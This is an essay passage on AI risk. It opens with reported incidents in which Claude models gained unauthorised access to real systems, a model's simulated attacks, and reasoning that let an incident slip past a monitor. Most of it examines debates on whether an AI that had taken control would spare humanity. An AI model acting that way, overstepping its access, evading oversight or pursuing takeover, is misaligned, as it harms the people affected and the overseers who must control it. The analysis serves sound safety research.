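Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The models therefore had a much better excuse than Mythos 5 had in AISI's test, although Anthropic found biased reasoning in these cases too. OpenAI, Meta and Google have also reported incidents involving their own models.

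Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more cases and found none as serious. Very few of those runs would have given a model both a hard hacking task and a real outsider to attack, so four in 481 million is not an estimate of the chance of an attack. The search also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan picked out. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's usual monitor would probably have missed one of the known incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

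*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

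Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that as models grow, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly. If models harm few people mainly because their abilities are limited, a low number of victims is poor evidence of restraint. Mythos 5 mostly gave up its simulated attacks when it met practical obstacles, and a more capable model would meet fewer of them.

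## Whether a far more powerful AI would spare humans out of slight kindness

Practical obstacles stopped many of Mythos 5's simulated attacks. If a later AI faced no such obstacles and had taken control from humanity, and nobody could punish it or return its favors, human survival would depend mainly on its preferences. It could put the land people live on and the sunlight they use to other purposes.

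The best-known debate about this took place on the forum LessWrong in 2023, between Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback. Both regard an AI takeover as a disaster. Christiano thought it had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, while Soares expected it to kill everyone. They disagreed about how likely such an AI is to be slightly kind and what slight kindness would do for people.

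### The price of sparing people

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) begins by arguing that an AI wouldn't have to hate people to kill everyone, because complete indifference would be enough. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze. It could also burn plants and animals for energy, and it might want to remove humans in case they built a rival AI.

Christiano replied, in the comments on Soares's essay, that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. He guessed that killing them would gain it between a trillionth and a billionth of its eventual resources. Most of the loss from sparing them comes from delay. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping Earth habitable might slow it down by about a month. During that month, the expansion of the universe would carry some distant galaxies permanently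 out of reach, but a month is very short compared with the time the AI would have to use the rest.

Even a tiny preference matters when satisfying it takes only a trillionth of one's resources. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Christiano believes people would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weak agents want. A millionth of yearly income is about $100 million, or just over a cent per person, so the claim is easy to accept.

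By kindness he means the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping existing weak agents get what they want. Trying to work out what cows want counts as kind in this sense, but keeping them because they look pretty in a field doesn't.

### Why Christiano expects some kindness

Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know, and they have more than a millionth of this kind of concern. Christiano takes that as evidence that it isn't very rare among minds. A sceptic could answer that every species finds its own quirks natural, and that by the same reasoning humans could expect aliens to like ice cream. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI will be kind, whereas humans would only think to ask about ice cream because they happen to like it.

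How much one example of a kind species should raise someone's estimate that another mind will be kind depends on their starting estimate and how firmly they hold it. Someone who treats every possible frequency of kindness among minds as equally likely starts at 50% and moves to 67% after seeing one kind species. Someone who starts at 1%, as firmly as if they had already seen 98 unkind minds, moves only to 2%.

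Christiano also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, which would give kindness many chances to appear. If an AI has N independent preferences and each has probability p of being kind, then

chance of at least one kind preference = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If an AI has 1,000 preferences and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of favoring human survival, the chance that at least one does is 63%. But if one feature of training shaped all the preferences together, that chance could stay close to one in a thousand. Preferences that are bad for humans would also have many chances to appear. Christiano accepts that when sparing humans takes so few resources, a tiny preference for people to be gone would matter as much as a tiny preference for them to stay.

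Selection would do little to remove such small amounts of kindness. An animal that spends a millionth of its effort on strangers loses almost nothing, and the same is true of an AI in training. Developers also train AI to imitate humans, who are somewhat kind, and reward it for treating people well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents. For example, our ancestors traded favours, could not track kinship exactly, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. AI has a different history, so he thinks it has almost no chance of ending up kind. Christiano thinks the length of the list makes kindness in AI more likely. If ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have had accidents too, and a sum of many small influences is less likely to be extreme than a single large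 one.

Christiano did find one of Yudkowsky's points compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it grows more capable. He agrees that an AI trained for long enough on cases where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually stop being kind. The shortcuts discussed earlier, which raise the task reward at the expense of someone who can't complain, are such cases, because an AI that rejects them out of kindness fails the task and loses far more than a billionth of the reward.

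### Many ways to care a little

Soares agreed that people could well have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on them in precisely the right way, but he doubts that it would find that way. He and Yudkowsky develop the point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The table adapts some of their examples.

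| What the AI cares about | What it might do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Granting wishes | Give everyone a budget of energy and matter to wish with | Somebody wishes for humanity's destruction |
| Satisfying present desires | Fulfil spiteful and vengeful desires along with the rest | People never outgrow their cruelty |
| Present moral values | Govern by the values of the 2020s forever | Moral progress stops |
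| All animals, counted almost equally | Build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals | Humans hardly matter |
| People, but also its own tastes | Edit people until it likes them better | The survivors are no longer much like us |

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly expect an AI that doesn't care about people at all. They don't predict any of these examples, but use them to argue that few of the ways an AI could "care a little" would lead to outcomes we would welcome.

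Soares doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks that if we met a young alien species, we would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it asked for. Another page of the supplement, *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, makes a similar point about nature. People campaign for pandas but neglect the giant earwig. If they had the technology, many would alter the parasites whose larvae eat their way out of living animals, perhaps by making them anaesthetise their hosts. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way might remove loneliness or music from us.

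Christiano answered that kind people usually check with those they are helping, and most try something else if the others hate it. He imagined a weaker species that can talk and wonders whether humans will murder it when they have nothing to gain. Humans might misjudge many of its wishes, but they would surely discover that it did not want to die, and they could also just leave it alone.

This is a good answer for outcomes that people would reject at once, but it works less well for slow changes. Soares had in mind people who accept every step and end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start. Asking them at each step would not prevent that. The discussion made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them. He thought the chance might be at least 1 in 1000, but he wasn't sure where his view would settle.

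Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought an AI of roughly human ability might share our idea of kindness, but he worried that a much more powerful mind would no longer share it after thinking it through. He suspected that after enough reflection, he himself would see no reason to favour beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over better ones who could exist instead. He compared this to how people who stop believing in sky gods stop making sacrifices to them without feeling they have become cruel.

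Christiano thought this kind of impartiality was typical of utilitarians but unusual in other people. He did not believe that people would lose 99% of their concern for existing beings by thinking longer. Another participant pointed out that an agent with some kindness could notice that its reflection was leading to a result that horrified it, and change course. That would help only if the AI could foresee the result, and Habryka was worried about changes that would seem reasonable at every stage to the mind going through them.

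### Sunlight for $77

In 2024 Yudkowsky argued against a cruder claim, that superintelligent AI will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for Earth would lose that fraction of its energy. The luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault then had $170 billion. The same fraction of his wealth is $77, and a stranger has no reason to expect him to hand it over just because he is rich.

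Trade doesn't guarantee people sunlight either. An AI gains by trading with them only if they produce more for it with the light than it could, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why they would.

Readers objected that Arnault has given a good deal to charity, so someone who predicted that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant to show only that a powerful mind won't give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. If Arnault handed out $77 at random until his money ran out, he would make about 2.2 billion gifts, far fewer than the number of possible gifts.

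The reply is sound for an indifferent AI, but not necessarily for a slightly kind one. People would have built the AI, and their writing would have filled its training data, so it would have more reason to form some preference about them than Arnault has about a stranger. That preference could still be of the wrong kind. Several readers complained that the post did not address Christiano's arguments, but it was not meant to.

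Yudkowsky also notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts. Eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Keeping people alive in shelters could use far less energy than keeping the planet as it is. An AI that cared just enough to provide the shelters would save everyone's life but let nearly everything else on Earth die.

### How much a small weight buys

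To "care a little" about people can mean giving them a small weight in one's preferences or spending a small share of one's resources on them, and these can be very different. Let the AI's total resources be 1, and let h be the share it spends on people. Three simple formulas give different values of h.

| Form of the AI's values | What it maximises | What it spends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value V on human survival | (1 − h), plus V if people survive | The cost of survival, c, if V is greater than c; otherwise nothing |
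| Diminishing returns | (1 − w) ln(1 − h) + w ln(h) | w |
| Linear, interchangeable values | (1 − w)(1 − h) + wh | Nothing, if w is below one half |

If the AI places a fixed value V on sparing humans, it compares V with the value of whatever else it could do with the resources. A reader of Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, gave the example of an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing 8 billion people would then lose it as many points as it would gain from 8 million stars, which is much more than the whole solar system is worth to it.

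An AI that would give up at most 8 million stars to spare humans would be giving up a tiny share of what it could reach. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's likely long-run position, puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 4 billion. At 100 billion stars each, that makes 4 × 10²⁰ stars, of which 8 million are about one part in 50 trillion. If sparing people meant giving up a billionth of the total, or 400 billion stars, this AI would kill everyone. It would do so even at a trillionth. A fixed value on human survival that seems large on Earth can be far too small to protect people from an AI that could use billions of galaxies.

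Diminishing returns help people a great deal. In the second formula, each extra unit spent on one aim adds less than the unit before, so the AI does best by dividing its resources. Setting the gain from another unit for people equal to the loss elsewhere gives

w / h = (1 − w) / (1 − h)

and so h = w. A weight of one billionth buys one billionth of the universe, or about four galaxies. The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. With square roots in place of logarithms, the share is only about w². A weight of one billionth then buys about 400 stars. People could live very well on 400 stars, but the AI would not accept a month's delay for their sake if that cost it anything close to a billionth.

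In the linear case, moving one unit to people always loses 1 − w and gains w, so if the first unit isn't worth giving, no later one is either. The same linearity is why dictators in the Fehr–Schmidt model give half or nothing. One critic of Greenblatt gave the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. She spends her whole fruit budget on peaches rather than putting 1% of it toward apples.

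Christiano largely avoids the problem by defining kindness as a share of resources. He also suggests thinking of a mind as an economy of smaller agents, some of which are kind. If a billionth of the agents are kind and each controls its own portion of the mind's resources, the kind ones can give a billionth of the total to people, even if every agent has linear values. Greenblatt told his critic that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns. He meant an AI that would make small sacrifices when faced with an actual choice, just as people would presumably refuse to kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy.

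Such a refusal is closer to leaving people's property alone than to giving them something. Most of List's students who had worked for their pay neither gave nor took money, so this disposition is familiar in humans. But it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three formulas, because the fixed value would have to grow with the size of the temptation.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume something closer to the linear case. The supplement says that for people to flourish, they must be part of the AI's "most preferred reachable outcome", and that an AI with a few humanlike drives differs from one that has all our values but gives them little weight. An AI that likes things resembling people could find an arrangement of matter it likes better than people, and use all the matter it has for that. Each conclusion follows from its own assumptions, so the dispute is over which assumptions a trained AI would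 satisfy.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt tried to put numbers on the whole question. He assumes that misaligned AI has already taken over, and he calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Keeping people physically alive would, he thinks, cost well under a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to do so at about 85%, and the chance that a small motivation proves insufficient at about 20%. Together these give

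0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. He then makes adjustments, for instance for a 30% chance of a much larger motivation (more than a thousandth), and adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of very many deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AI that wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |
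| The takeover itself | No figure; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

Overall, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction and puts the expected share of people who die at about half. He counts changing people against their will into someone very different as death, so his estimate of deaths includes the edited humans Soares worries about.

Besides kindness, the 85% estimate includes the possibility that the AI spares people because distant civilisations would reward it for doing so. In a reply to a reader, Greenblatt put the chance of slight kindness by itself at roughly 50%. With that figure, the chance that a small motivation exists and is sufficient drops from 68% to 40%.

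Other people's estimates differ a lot. The reader who proposed the example with stars put the chance that an AI would have any motivation to spare people at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that it would acquire one in training at 1%. The reader thinks that training an AI to care about people in a way that survives superintelligence would take such successful alignment work that the AI would probably not have taken over. Greenblatt thinks a weak preference of this kind could easily arise without much effort.

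In 2026 Levin replied that the outcome is likely to be close to all or nothing. Without assuming a takeover, he gives a 63% chance that AI kills less than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills all or nearly all of them, and an 8% chance of anything in between. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. He thinks people would fight rather than let industry boil the oceans, and an AI that had to fight them would have a reason to kill them all.

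Levin compares this with airliner accidents, in which usually nobody dies, but when anyone does, very often everyone does. The comparison supports expecting one extreme or the other, but it doesn't show how likely each is. His point about resistance is harder to dismiss, because resistance changes how much an AI would give up by sparing people. The figure of a billionth assumes that they pose no danger. Greenblatt agrees that slight kindness would do little to prevent killings that help an AI win or keep power, but he notes that human coups often kill few people. An AI that gained control gradually might never face a war.

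### Rivals and impatience

The claim that an AI would give up little by sparing humans also assumes that one AI, or a group that can make binding agreements, controls the expansion. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AI systems as a group lose almost nothing by waiting a month, but one of them can lose a great deal if it waits and the others don't.

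Suppose two equally powerful AIs each double their industry every month, and one stops for a month to move people into shelters. When it starts again, its rival is twice as large. If they then divide the universe in proportion to their size, the one that stopped gets a third instead of half, so it loses a third of what it would have had. A lone AI would lose only a billionth from the same delay, which is over 300 million times less.

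If both agreed to wait, each would again lose almost nothing by sparing humans. Many people expect superintelligent systems to be good at making such agreements, but they would have to become good at it early enough. If several generations of AI systems competed first, those that waited for nobody would have gained an advantage in each generation, and there might be little kindness left by the time any of them could negotiate.

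Impatience raises the price even for a lone AI. If the AI discounts the future at a rate δ per year, a delay of t years costs it

1 − e^(−δt)

of the value of everything that comes after. At 1% a year, a one-month delay costs about one part in 1,200. That is some 800,000 times the billionth in Greenblatt's estimate, and only a fairly large concern for people would cover it. For a month to cost less than a billionth, the AI would have to discount by less than about 0.000001% a year. Few people are that patient about anything.

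Greenblatt mentions impatience among the reasons a small motivation to spare humans might fail. He adds that an impatient AI would gain less from taking over, because much of what it valued would have lost its worth by the time it won, and that it might prefer to make a deal with humans early on. Impatience therefore makes a takeover less likely but more deadly if it happens.

An AI could also care slightly about people but never act on it. Human organisations are bad at carrying out very minor aims unrelated to their main work, even when those aims would take very few resources. Greenblatt thinks this is possible for AI but unlikely.

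### What the treatment of animals supports

Both sides appeal to animals. Christiano argues that powerful minds can care about weak ones, because people spend at least something on the wishes of cows. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, also from the supplement, is more pessimistic. The number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, once cars replaced them. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people are fond of them, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be less fond of us.

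Christiano's measure, the share of resources an agent spends on the weak, leaves out what the agent does to them with the rest. People could easily spend a millionth of their income on animal welfare while spending far more on raising and killing farm animals. An AI with the same mixture of motives would pass Christiano's test but might still treat us appallingly.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligent AI might not treat humans as badly as humans treat animals. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of being used for meat, milk and eggs, and wild species mostly die out where preserving them is expensive or difficult. An AI with mature technology would have no use for human labour or flesh, and could protect people with a tiny share of its resources. It would therefore lack the main motives behind the worst things humans do to animals. The essay still assumes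 that the AI cares at least slightly whether people survive, and suggests that training on human text might be enough to make it care.

Being useless to a mature AI would remove its motive to factory-farm humans, but also its practical motive to keep them alive. Before cars, people bred millions of horses for work, whether or not they loved them. Humans would be in the position of the horses that remained after cars replaced them, which depend on people's affection. We can learn little about how much affection an AI would have for humans from how people treat useful animals.

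Animals also can't explain what they want. People may neglect a frog partly because they don't know what would satisfy it, whereas humans could tell an AI that they would like to live. The essay on disempowerment suggests an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses as a better comparison. Most people probably wouldn't let it die out if saving it were safe and trivially cheap. That seems right, but it is a guess, and many peoples in history lost their land even though they could explain what they wanted. Taking their land was profitable, and the octopuses would be safe only if taking theirs were much less profitable.

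### Which premises the experiments bear on

Christiano's premise about people has the best support. Players in dictator games give a stranger 28% on average, so people clearly have at least one millionth of concern for others. There is also some evidence about how that concern changes with the amount at stake. Spanish students who might win a prize 200 times larger promised about 92 times as much to charity. If they had a fixed sum in mind, they would have promised the same amount for either prize, and if their values were linear, most would have promised all or nothing. Their behaviour is closest to diminishing returns, although the larger prize was only €1,000, far less than the resources of a galaxy.

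The games provide much less evidence about whether people would reshape those they help. In a dictator game, one player gives money to another, who spends it as she likes. The giver has no way to change the recipient, so the games don't test Soares's claim that humans who help others have strong opinions about what those others should become.

The level of concern in dispute is far too small to measure in models with existing tests. A model that gave nothing in 750 dictator games could still give something once in every 250. When HarvestBench's instructions didn't mention morality, the reasoning models drove over most animals rather than use about 1% of their fuel on a detour. Any value they placed on an animal was usually less than 1% of a tank. This is evidence against substantial kindness, but it is compatible with a concern of one part in a billion.

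It is also unclear how far evidence about current models applies to a far more powerful AI. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that language models are not ruthless because they get their abilities almost entirely by imitating humans, who mostly aren't. He thinks an AI can go far beyond what humans have done only by searching for whatever actions achieve its goals, and that systems built this way are ruthless unless their designers find a way to prevent it. Evolution gave humans social instincts that restrain their ruthlessness, but Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to give an AI something equivalent.

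One of Byrnes's readers objected that an AI might learn its aims by imitation and then pursue them by search, in which case it could keep fairly human aims as it grew more capable. Results on reward training partly support both views. In a prisoner's dilemma, Tennant and colleagues' model defected when rewarded for its own points, as Byrnes would expect, but cooperated when rewarded for the joint total. The model became good at getting what its training rewarded, and that could include another player's interests. But this experiment with a small model can't show whether those interests would still count after an AI had become far more capable.

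Researchers could test the form of a model's concern before anyone can measure its size. They could adapt the sharing test proposed earlier by separately varying how many units the model holds and how many it must give up to help the stranger. A model that placed a fixed value on the stranger's welfare would give up the same maximum number of units whether it held 100 or 100 million. If it was instead willing to give up a certain share of its holdings, that maximum would rise as its holdings grew. A model with linear values would treat the stranger's welfare as one more use for the units, and would stop helping as soon as a better use appeared. The test would show which of these three formulas fits a present-day model, and so which side's assumption is more accurate for that model. However, an AI able to rewrite its own preferences might not keep the same form.
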